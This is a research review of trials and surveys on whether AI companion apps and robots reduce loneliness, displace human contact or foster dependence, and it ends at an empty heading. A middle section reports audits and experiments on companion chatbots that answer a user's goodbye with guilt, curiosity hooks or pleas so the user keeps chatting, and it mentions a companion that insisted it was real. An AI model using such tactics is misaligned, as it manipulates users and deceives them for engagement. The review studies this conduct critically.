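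The groups differed over time only in how much they wanted company. On a scale from 1 to 5, Replika users averaged 1.95 after one week and word-game players averaged 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and gone after three. Wanting company could be a good sign if it led people to ring a friend, but the chats could also have left them wanting more company than they had, which would make them lonelier. Loneliness did not differ between the groups, so the trial gives little support to either interpretation.

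Guingrich and Graziano also looked at whether Replika affected some people more than others. Users who saw it as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a strong correlation of 0.71 on the last day. But both measures were users' own opinions of Replika, and seeing it as humanlike was not significantly related to scores on the social health scale. An enthusiastic user might rate Replika highly on both questions without seeing friends more often or enjoying their company more.

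### A robot with human operators

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports the trial most favourable to a device. The trial, in and around Tokyo, enrolled 73 people aged 65 or over who lived alone and already scored as lonely. Their average age was 82, and nearly all were women. Half received a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks. The others received nothing then but could have the robot afterwards.

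When a participant spoke to the robot, it sent the recording to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. The robot also delivered medication reminders and quizzes automatically. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day.

On the full UCLA scale, loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 points without it. The difference of 3.1 points (interval 0.4 to 5.9) is a standardised effect of about 0.28, smaller than the 0.48 from frequent phone calls in Texas. The 3.1-point difference just exceeds the smallest meaningful change used in HEAL-HOA, 2.86 points, but the interval includes differences far too small to matter. Well-being improved slightly, and contact with friends and relatives did not change (a difference of 0.1 contacts a month).

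People wrote the replies, so this is closer to a trial of remote befriending than of an AI companion. Murayama and Takase argue that the results probably apply to automated robots too, since users of those robots describe similar experiences. But they report that participants found the conversations more authentic because a person had written the words. If that is part of why the robot worked, an automated version might work less well. Comparing the two would be simple, because the same robot could deliver replies from operators to one group and from a language model to another.

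Another weakness is that staff from SECOM, one of the two companies that provided the service, installed the robots and handed out the questionnaires. Participants filled these in themselves, and the analysts did not know who had received a robot. Still, gratitude may have influenced the answers, as it can in befriending services.

*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) then examined who improved most. It combined the original robot users with the comparison group, which had since had its own four weeks with the robot. Across all 67 people, loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points while they had the robot. People who had less contact with others beforehand improved more, by about 2 points for each step down a three-step scale of contact.

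This is a useful lead, because isolated people are the ones most likely to need a companion. But everyone in this analysis had the robot, so the analysis can't show whether isolated people would have improved without one. Murayama and Takase present the lead as an idea for future trials. They also caution that the larger improvement among the loneliest participants may be regression to the mean.

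The two papers are also hard to reconcile. The original robot users improved by 3.7 points, so an average of 2.6 for everyone means the comparison group improved by only about 1.5 points when it later got the robot. But after adjusting for age, health and other characteristics, the 2026 analysis reports that the original users improved 3.2 points less than the comparison group. The adjustment reverses the order of the two groups in such a small sample, which is a reason to treat all the results of that analysis with caution.

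### Other trials and pooled estimates

Some other trials have had favourable results. De Freitas cites a six-week trial with college students in which an AI companion designed for wellness reduced loneliness compared with no app. The students who used it also felt more connected to their university. This is the strongest counterexample to Li's result, because it involved similar people over a longer period. However, the comparison favoured the app more than Li's did, because students without an app had no daily activity to match the chats and no reason to expect an improvement.

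*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a 12-week study of 50 older people who lived alone with chronic pain. The study had two groups, which both used a voice assistant twice a day, and loneliness decreased significantly in the group with a more elaborate routine. Because everyone used an assistant, the study can't show how much of that decrease the assistant caused.

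Reviews that combine many studies report different average effects, mainly because they include different products and kinds of study. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, one of the favourable reviews, pools ten studies of older people and finds an improvement of 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52). This figure measures change from before to after use, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway, as do the before-and-after results from befriending services.

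Randomised trials alone give a much less certain picture. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found three that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total. The combined effect was −0.67, where negative numbers favour the AI, but the interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23. That range includes both a very large benefit and a very large harm. The five befriending trials that measured loneliness gave a far more precise estimate, with an average benefit close to zero and an interval less than a tenth as wide.

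*Digital bridges to social connection* (Hansen, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent review of digital programmes. It covers 40 randomised trials published since 2022, with 6,062 participants. It does not combine all the results into a single average, which is sensible because the programmes ranged from online dance classes to quitting social media. The table shows its results for loneliness by type of programme.

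| Type of programme | Trials | Standardised effect (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational robots and chatbots | 2 | −0.08 (−0.64 to 0.48) |
| Robotic pets | 2 | −1.17 (−2.24 to −0.11) |
| Support from people by phone or online | 2 | −0.27 (−1.29 to 0.75) |
| Psychological self-help | 13 | −0.19 (−0.31 to −0.07) |
| Psychological programmes in groups | 6 | −0.34 (−0.52 to −0.15) |

The estimate for conversational robots and chatbots is of little use for judging today's AI companions. It comes from two trials. One placed talking robots in care homes and had 24 participants, and the other gave 68 young Poles either a therapy chatbot or a self-help book. The estimate for human support has an even wider interval, so the review doesn't show that people do better than machines. The clearest benefits come from programmes that teach ways of coping, especially in groups.

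Robotic pets have the largest effect, but it comes from a robotic seal for people with dementia and a robotic cat for dialysis patients, neither of which holds a conversation. *Wired for companionship*, a review of social robots for older people, also reports a large average effect of −0.59 across 19 studies. Only eight of those had a comparison group, and their average was −0.88, with an interval from −1.71 to almost zero. A company that sells a talking companion shouldn't cite these figures for its product, since they include products that work quite differently.

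Hansen and colleagues rated only two of the 40 trials they reviewed at low risk of bias and 21 at high risk. Only ten trials followed people after the programme ended. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that researchers have run more randomised trials of therapy chatbots than of companions, and that most evidence on companions comes from interviews and surveys. Evidence that a chatbot can teach therapy exercises for depression doesn't show that a companion relieves loneliness.

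### Why the results differ

The timing of the questions best explains why the trials' results differ. De Freitas's team asked how people felt right after a chat and found relief. Li and the Princeton researchers asked about loneliness in general and found no clear change. Both patterns appeared among the same students in Li's trial, whose mood was better after a chat but whose loneliness had hardly changed by the end. These results are consistent with a chat helping for an hour or so and having little effect on the rest of the day.

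Low loneliness at the start may also have hidden a benefit. Only the Japanese trial selected lonely people, and it found an improvement. Most of Li's students were rarely lonely, according to Petrova, so they had less room to improve. That can't fully explain why Sam did no better than a journal, because loneliness fell among the students who texted one another, who also had less room to improve. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's trial, thinks companions might help more isolated people, such as the elderly, who don't have a campus full of potential friends.

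The length of the trials is a weaker explanation. Texting with a student made a difference within two weeks, but three weeks with Replika produced no clear benefit. Some benefits or harms could take longer to appear. In the much larger French trial, the chatbot users were lonelier after 28 days. Li's trial and the Princeton trial were too small to rule out a modest increase in loneliness. Zhao and colleagues found that people became less lonely when they stopped using AI.

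Comparison groups also matter. The favourable results in Japan and in the six-week college trial came from comparisons with no service. In the trials that used a journal or word games as the comparison, the companion did no better than these other daily activities. A small benefit from having a routine would produce this pattern. The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT can't test this explanation, because everyone in it used a chatbot.

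It is less clear whether research chatbots differ from commercial ones in ways that affect loneliness. Sam was instructed that it was not a human peer and should not press students to reveal personal things. Julia Freeland Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, contrasts this with a Replika character that insisted it was real and offered to introduce her to its mother. A commercial app may create a stronger attachment, which could bring more comfort or more harm. Replika did no better than word games in the Princeton trial, but Guingrich and Graziano had asked participants not to share sensitive information with it. People who confide in their companion might benefit more.

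All these trials also assigned a companion to people who had not chosen one. Someone who downloads Replika, designs a character and pays for it probably expects more from it than a paid participant does. The trials could therefore underestimate the benefit to customers. Researchers could test this by recruiting people who are about to sign up and asking a random half to wait, although waiting lists tend to exaggerate benefits.

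Newer models could also change the results. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini and Jessie on GPT-3 and later GPT-4, and companies now have much more capable models. Better conversation would probably help if the chatbots had failed because they lacked understanding or tact. But Sam already showed more empathy than the students did, so even more empathy may not be enough.

### AI companions and befriending under the same checks

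The table applies the same checks to the four main AI and robot trials and to four befriending trials. Preregistration means researchers publish their plan before they see the results. An entry in a public trial registry serves a similar purpose, but researchers sometimes register late or leave out details of the analysis.

| Trial | Lonely at entry | Comparison | Length | Loneliness measured after the end | Preregistration | Attrition | Harms recorded | Independence from the seller |
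|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessie, De Freitas's team | Not required | Daily loneliness ratings | 7 days | No | Yes | 23% with chatbot, 14% without | No | Yes, researchers' own chatbot |
| Sam, Li | Not required | Another student or a journal | 14 days | No, only continued use | Yes | No figure in UBC's summary | Daily mood | Yes, researchers' own chatbot |
| Replika, Guingrich and Graziano | Not required | Word games | 21 days | No, other outcomes after 4 weeks | Yes | 15% | Users' views on harm to relationships | Yes, university team |
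| BOCCO emo, Murayama and Takase | Yes | No service | 4 weeks | No | Trial registry | 7% | No | Partly, provider's staff handed out questionnaires |
| Texas calls | Not required | No calls | 4 weeks | No | Trial registry | 11% with calls, 1% without | 34 alerts to staff | Nothing for sale |
| HEAL-HOA calls | Yes | Two taught programmes | 4 weeks | Yes, until month 12 | Trial registry | 50% of the befriended by month 12 | Deaths | Nothing for sale |
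| London befriending | Not required | One conversation and a booklet | 12 months | No, other outcomes after 6 months | Trial registry | 26% at 12 months | No count given | Nothing for sale |
| PLINY calls | Not required | No programme | Up to 18 weeks | Yes, at 6 months | Trial registry | 20% | No count given | Nothing for sale |

AI trials are at least as sound as befriending trials in several respects. Guingrich and Graziano lost 15% of their participants and the Japanese trial 7%, while HEAL-HOA lost half of its befriended group over a much longer period. Screenshots and chat records also show exactly how much people used the companion, whereas some patients in the London trial never met their befriender. De Freitas and Li tested chatbots that their own teams had designed, which gave them some interest in success, but Li still published a disappointing result. The Texas team had a similar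 interest in its calls.

Some AI trials also use better comparisons than the Texas trial, which had neither word games nor human partners. Word games take up the same time as a companion, and the human partners in Li's trial show what a person can achieve in the same two weeks.

The biggest shortcoming of the four AI trials is their short follow-up; none measured loneliness after access to the companion ended. Guingrich and Graziano contacted participants again after four weeks, and 133 of the 155 replied, but the survey left out the loneliness scale. The Texas trial also did not measure loneliness after its intervention ended. Longer follow-up matters because early improvements may not last. In HEAL-HOA, the befriended group's small early improvement was no longer significant two months after the calls stopped.

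Researchers can keep in touch with participants in trials of AI companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes experiments on chatbots that seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. In the single-session experiment, 86.5% of 1,506 British adults came back a month later.

Trials would also be better if they selected lonely participants. Three of the four AI and robot trials, and most of the befriending trials, admitted people whether or not they were lonely. A maker who promises to relieve loneliness needs results from lonely people, and a three-question screening test is enough to find them.

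Both fields have limited records of harm. Li's team tracked mood, and the Princeton team asked whether Replika had harmed users' relationships, but none of the AI trials has a record comparable to the Texas callers' alerts to staff. A chatbot trial could keep a similar record by having someone review alarming messages and count how often participants needed help.

Replika is the only automated companion in the table that the public can use. None of these trials tested Nomi, ElliQ or Meela. The Texas design would suit Meela's phone calls well, and a trial that used it and added a follow-up some months later would give care homes much better evidence than a satisfaction survey.

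## Long-term use and contact with other people

Most randomised trials of AI companions last a month or less, which is too short to show whether users gradually lose touch with friends. Two studies that followed chatbot users for about a year found that social use was associated with more loneliness or lower well-being, but neither shows that the chatbots caused this. The best experimental evidence that AI use reduces contact with people comes from ChatGPT users, who mostly wanted help with practical tasks.

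### A year of surveys in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes since the last survey, including regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

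The surveys measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. On the single question, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. On the broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

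The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, which depends on answers to one question. The broader measure of loneliness is more stable, so four months of extra chatbot use may not be enough to change it. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions.

Researchers usually separate the two directions with a cross-lagged model, which predicts people's answers from their answers to the previous survey:

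later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier use

later use = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier loneliness

The first equation controls for earlier loneliness, so *b* shows whether heavier users become lonelier than lighter users who started out equally lonely. Similarly, *d* shows whether lonelier people go on to use chatbots more than others who started with the same level of use. Folk and Dunn's results on emotional isolation correspond to positive values of *b* and *d*.

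The simple model doesn't separate lasting differences between people from changes within a person. A shy man might be lonelier than average and use chatbots more than average in every survey, without either causing the other. A newer version estimates each person's usual level and analyzes only departures from it. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applies this version to 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 to 98, surveyed four times between 2011 and 2022. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey (β = −0.07), and loneliness did not predict later use. The internet may reduce loneliness when it connects people with one another, but the Dutch participants were older and their surveys were about three years apart, so the contrast with chatbots is only suggestive.

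Neither version can rule out the effects of other changes between surveys. A nurse might move to night shifts in March, start chatting to a bot on her breaks, and by September have lost touch with friends who work days. Loneliness caused by the shifts would then appear in the model as an effect of the chatbot. Folk and Dunn asked about some such events, including house moves, breakups and new relationships. A breakup tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use. Dropout is also a problem, because only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

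### Companion users with few human ties

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI by choice. On this companion platform, people chat with characters that they or other users have created. Participants had used it for over a month and talked to at least three characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

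The survey measured well-being with six statements, each rated from 1 to 7, about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Loneliness therefore made up only a sixth of the score. Participants also reported how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters.

The 11.8% who used the chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than other users with equally intense use (interval 0.25 to 0.70). The paper reports this figure as standardised, but the regression results show that well-being stayed on its 1-to-7 scale. Judging by the spread of answers in the team's later survey, the gap is about 0.36 standard deviations. The gap was 0.32 points when the team instead counted as companionship users everyone who described a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner", about half the sample.

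People with fewer confidants were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, but only by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation in network size. Network size was much more strongly associated with well-being, at about half a point per standard deviation. In a model with network size but not intensity of use, well-being differed by 0.22 points between people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship and other users, and the interval only just excluded zero.

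In the paper's own figures, more intense use went with higher well-being across the whole sample, and the relationship was stronger for people with few confidants. The coefficients imply that each standard deviation of intensity goes with well-being 0.36 points higher for someone with a small network (one standard deviation below average) and 0.14 points higher for someone with a large one (one standard deviation above). These figures contradict the university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks.

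People who came mainly for companionship were an exception, because heavier use was not associated with their well-being. In this group, each standard deviation increase in confiding was associated with well-being about 0.3 points lower. Confiding in software may be bad for people, or unhappy people may have more to confide.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a companion makes up for a shortage of friends. If it does, companionship use should be associated with better outcomes among people with small networks than among people with large ones. They found no sign of this, although the interval includes a modest benefit. Because each participant answered only one survey, the study can't show that anyone's loneliness got worse.

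### Character.AI users a year later

In their next study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Both surveys used the same six well-being statements and measured how intensely people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

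People who used Character.AI's chatbots intensely at the start tended to still do so a year later, and they were also more likely to use them for companionship by then. Another 108 people had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who still used them, the number who described their chatbots as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217, so people can start using them for fun and later come to see them as companions.

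People who used the chatbot more intensely at the second survey reported lower well-being, after adjusting for their well-being and use a year earlier (−0.08 standard deviations, interval −0.14 to −0.01). The figures were similar for companionship use (−0.06) and confiding (−0.07), though the confiding result could be due to chance. Use at the first survey had no clear direct link with well-being a year later. This means the link is between use and well-being reported on the same day, so it is unclear which came first. For example, someone whose year went badly might have turned to the chatbot only in the final month.

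The second survey also included one question about time spent with other people in person. More intense chatbot users reported less of it (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying these coefficients gives about −0.02 for the path through in-person time, which leaves −0.06 of the link between chatbot use and well-being unexplained. Although the unexplained part is no longer statistically significant, in-person time accounts for less than a third of the link, so the results don't support the abstract's conclusion that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" it.

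The more serious problem is that the first survey had no question about in-person time. Heavy users may have seen few people all along, in which case the chatbot did not reduce their contact with others. To show that it did, the study would have needed data showing that contact fell after use increased.

The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being than those who did not, which explains part of the fall in raw average life satisfaction from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure.

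### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues avoided many of these problems by randomly assigning how long people would stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. About half had to stop for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

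Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). That is about a quarter of the change that the HEAL-HOA team treats as meaningful. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16. By then participants were free to use AI again, but the 14-day group reported using it less than the others, so the result doesn't show that the benefit lasts if people return to their earlier level of use.

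People who gave up AI for two weeks also had more contact with others. They reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 standard deviations) and interacted with more people each day (0.15). Time spent socialising rose by 0.13, which chance could explain, but the gap between the groups widened significantly over the two weeks. Time spent working and general mood did not change noticeably.

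Participants' written answers suggest how this happened. In the 14-day group, 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help they would normally have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Others reported having fewer distractions or feeling more present in conversations. About 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

The experiment also has weaknesses. In the one-day group, 26% of participants dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, though the results were similar after adjusting for this. The 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the others could earn less than $6. All participants knew how long they had gone without AI, so some may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly.

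This evidence is only indirect for AI companions. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations dealt with relationships or personal reflection. A companion might displace more contact than ChatGPT does, because it takes up time that people would otherwise spend looking for company, or less, because a person who talks to Replika at two in the morning may have nobody else to call. Repeating the experiment with companion users would help settle this, although some may be emotionally dependent on the companion and find the break distressing.

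### Displacement or practice

The displacement hypothesis is that time with the companion replaces time with people. The opposite hypothesis is that a companion builds confidence for human contact. A shy person could rehearse a difficult conversation with it, or get used to talking about themselves, and then find it easier to approach others. Both effects could occur, in different people or in the same person at different times.

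Apart from the ChatGPT experiment, most of the evidence for displacement is weak. In the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less, but MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* acknowledges that lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes experiments in which people imagined talking to an emotionally intelligent chatbot. The more immersive the imagined chatbot was, the closer people felt to it and the less they wanted offline relationships. What people want just after imagining a chatbot may have little to do with how often they see their friends.

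There is even less evidence that companions build confidence. *AI-Based Social Connection Interventions of Emerging Categories of Support for Older Adults*, a review of 47 articles, mentions several studies in which AI products seemed to stimulate older people's social networks. But the review covers social robots and robotic pets as well as chatbots, and a robotic seal in a care home can get residents talking to each other, which a private app can't. The only relevant evidence from the Princeton trial is that some Replika users thought the app had helped their relationships.

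Measuring social anxiety would test the confidence hypothesis directly, because anxiety should fall if companions provide useful practice. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* instead reports that students who felt more supported by chatbots were more anxious about social interaction at the next survey, in both intervals between the three surveys. Anxiety in turn predicted more loneliness. Yet perceived support at the second survey also directly predicted less loneliness at the third, so a chatbot might comfort students while making them warier of people. The researchers could not fit the version of the cross-lagged model that removes lasting differences between people to their data, so anxious students may just be the ones who value chatbots most.

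Chatbots' agreeableness may explain why practice with them doesn't carry over to other people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* suggests that it reduces the vulnerability and risk of conversation. Somebody who fears rejection may need to take that risk to learn that it usually turns out well. They can't learn this from a companion that never rejects anyone, though one that suggested a small step, such as inviting a neighbour for coffee, might still help.

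The short Japanese and Princeton trials found neither displacement nor confidence-building, but both trials were small. So far, displacement has somewhat more support, mainly because an experiment with a general assistant found it.

### Who gains and who loses

People with few human contacts seem to have the most to gain, since a companion has less to displace. The more isolated robot users in Japan appeared to benefit more, but the first Character.AI study found no such advantage. The Character.AI users were mostly young adults who had chosen the app themselves, whereas the Japanese participants were much older and received replies written by people. A service that helps isolated older people may therefore do little for isolated young adults.

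Feeling close to an AI companion is a poor guide to who benefits, since a user may sincerely describe it as a caring friend and still be lonely. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt an intimate bond. People with closer bonds reported much more of the care and belonging a relationship can provide, but loneliness varied only weakly between the groups.

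How long people have used AI may also matter. In the ChatGPT experiment, giving it up reduced loneliness more among people who had held an account for longer, but minutes of daily use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more of their day. If the same applies to companions, trials that introduce them to new users could miss a harm that appears only after a year or two.

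### Measuring contact with other people

Researchers have several ways to measure contact, and each can miss a kind of displacement that another would pick up.

| Measure | What people report | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact diary | Whom they met or spoke to each day | Changes within days, including brief chats | Days when people are too busy to fill it in |
| Network size | How many relatives and friends they see or confide in | Gradual gain or loss of close ties | Friends who stay close but meet less often |
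| Time use | Hours spent with other people | A shift of time from people to the companion | Whether the time was enjoyable |

A survey can use any of these, but it must use the same one at least twice. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, measured the social networks of 427 people in Guangzhou only once, using the six-question Lubben scale, so they couldn't distinguish people who had lost friends since they started using AI from people who never had many.

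The measure also has to be precise enough for the amount of contact at stake:

time lost with people = time with the companion × share that would otherwise have been with people

Suppose someone talks to a companion for two hours a day, and a tenth of that time would otherwise have gone to people. They lose 12 minutes of human contact a day, or 73 hours a year. The second Character.AI survey probably wouldn't detect this loss, because its question grouped everything from one to two hours a day into one category. A small trial might not detect it either, since the interval for daily activity time in the London befriending trial was 100 minutes wide.

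Two weeks was long enough to detect a change in daily contact in the ChatGPT experiment, but the gap between the groups was still growing when it ended. Friendships probably take longer to weaken, so a study of displacement should follow people for at least a year. Participants could keep a diary for a week at the start and again after one month, and researchers could then measure contact and loneliness every four months. With three or more surveys, researchers can check whether use rises first, then contact falls, and then loneliness increases.

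Randomisation would make such a study much more convincing. Stanford HAI reports that the Character.AI researchers are considering remedies such as usage limits and referrals to human support. A company could give one of these features to a random half of its users and compare the two halves' contact with other people over the year. The study would need about 1,570 people per group at the end to detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, which is how much loneliness fell among people who gave up ChatGPT. If it lost participants at the same rate as the year-long Character.AI survey, it would have to start with about 4,200 per group.

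## Dependency and what happens when the companion is withdrawn

Some people grieve when a companion app closes or changes, but there is little evidence on how many users become dependent or whether the apps cause the dependence. The largest trial to measure dependence, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, found no clear difference in dependence between the kinds of chatbot and conversation it compared, and it had no group without a chatbot. A more direct test would be to take the companion away for a while and record how users cope.

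### Four patterns of use

Frequent use, attachment, emotional dependence and problematic use are distinct, though they often occur together. A retired teacher who chats to Replika for an hour after dinner is a frequent user. She is attached if she feels close to the character, and emotionally dependent if she can't settle on evenings when the app is down. Her use is problematic if she stays up with it until three and keeps missing choir practice the next morning.

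| Pattern | Meaning | How researchers measure it | Illustrative question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Talking to the companion often or for long periods | App records or screenshots | How many minutes did you use it today? | Doesn't show why people use it |
| Attachment | Feeling a bond with the companion | Ratings of closeness | How close do you feel to it? | A strong bond may do no harm |
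| Emotional dependence | Needing the companion to feel well, with distress when it is absent or changes | ADS-9, scored from 1 to 5 | Do you feel anxious when you can't reach it? | Adapted from a scale about human relationships |
| Problematic use | Use that is hard to control and interferes with sleep, work or relationships | PCUS, scored from 1 to 5 | Have you lost sleep because of it? | Written for ChatGPT, not for companions |

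The MIT and OpenAI researchers used both scales, according to OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). A third scale, LLM-D12, separates emotional dependence on a chatbot from dependence on it for tasks. That distinction is useful because a programmer who can't work without ChatGPT may have no emotional attachment to it.

All these scales rely on people's own judgement, and someone who has never gone a day without a companion can only guess how they would feel without it. Averages can also hide the people of most concern. If 95 users out of 100 score 1 for dependence and five score 4, the average is only 1.15. Studies should report the number of high scorers as well as the average.

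### Why loyal users are hard to interpret

High attendance is a good sign in a befriending trial such as HEAL-HOA, which offered each person at most eight calls. Someone who completed six had received most of the programme, and nobody earned anything from an additional call.

A companion app has no such limit, and its maker earns more when people stay. A customer who still subscribes after a year may find the app helpful or may have tried to give it up and failed. Retention figures look the same in both cases. A company could distinguish these cases by asking subscribers whether they use the app more than they would like and whether they have tried to cut down.

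Usage in trials is also hard to interpret because researchers often pay for it. Participants in the Princeton trial earned bonuses for regular use, so their good attendance is weak evidence of Replika's appeal. Word games led to stronger habits than Replika did in that trial, which suggests that a daily habit isn't in itself a sign of emotional dependence.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

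People spend some of their time with a companion after trying to leave the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a set of studies of these attempts to leave. The researchers first audited six apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye.

Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no such replies, so companion software can be built without them.

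The team then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye, after which they could leave or keep chatting. Jessie's reply to the goodbye was chosen at random. When Jessie simply said goodbye back, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. With four other replies, including a plea not to leave and a description of Jessie grabbing the user by the arm, people stayed for 42 to 63 seconds.

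When Jessie hinted at one more thing to say, people stayed because they were curious. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time, and neither did anger, though anger led people to send more messages, often to answer back. The team read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely.

Guilt did not explain the extra time either, but these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites Replika users who describe guilt and shame at deleting or neglecting their character. The same plea might have much more effect on someone who has known a companion for a year.

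The experiment shows that a company can lengthen a session through the wording of one message. It doesn't show that repeating such tactics makes anyone dependent, and users may learn to ignore them. The company may also lose customers, since in a later experiment manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. A trial that records time with a companion should at least count the minutes after a user says goodbye separately, because they are poor evidence that the user wanted to continue.

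### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the kind of chatbot or conversation affects dependence. The 981 adult participants each received $100 to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Together they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal subjects, non-personal subjects or subjects the person chose). Weekly questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

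The team registered two questions in advance: whether the engaging voice had different effects from text and the neutral voice, and whether personal conversations had different effects from the other two types. The revised paper, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The first version, from March 2025, had described the engaging voice as especially good at reducing loneliness, and much of the press coverage dates from then.

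About 327 people used each way of communicating. With groups of that size, the confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends about 0.15 standard deviations either way, and less after adjusting for starting scores. A large difference between voice and text over the trial's four weeks is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

In the trial's best-known result, people who chose to use the chatbot more finished the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so this link has the same weakness as those in the year-long surveys. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk.

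The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. To find out whether more use causes dependence, researchers would have to randomise usage time, for example by assigning people to 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day.

Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end of the month. Every group used a chatbot, so this drop is weak evidence of benefit, just as the link with heavy use is weak evidence of harm. A group without a chatbot could not sensibly have answered questions about depending on one, but it would have shown what happened to loneliness and social contact over the same four weeks.

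*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial participants' preference for discussing personal issues with a human or an AI did vary with the type of conversation. Among people assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% over the 28 days and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own subjects, the corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those who kept to non-personal subjects.

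The trial assigned conversation topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused this shift. However, the shift was not one of the trial's four main outcomes, and people may not act on a preference they state in a questionnaire. Shi and colleagues think each good experience makes a person more likely to choose AI again, until it displaces other people. The same figures could also arise if participants simply learned that ChatGPT was more helpful than they had expected.

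### When reliance becomes overreliance

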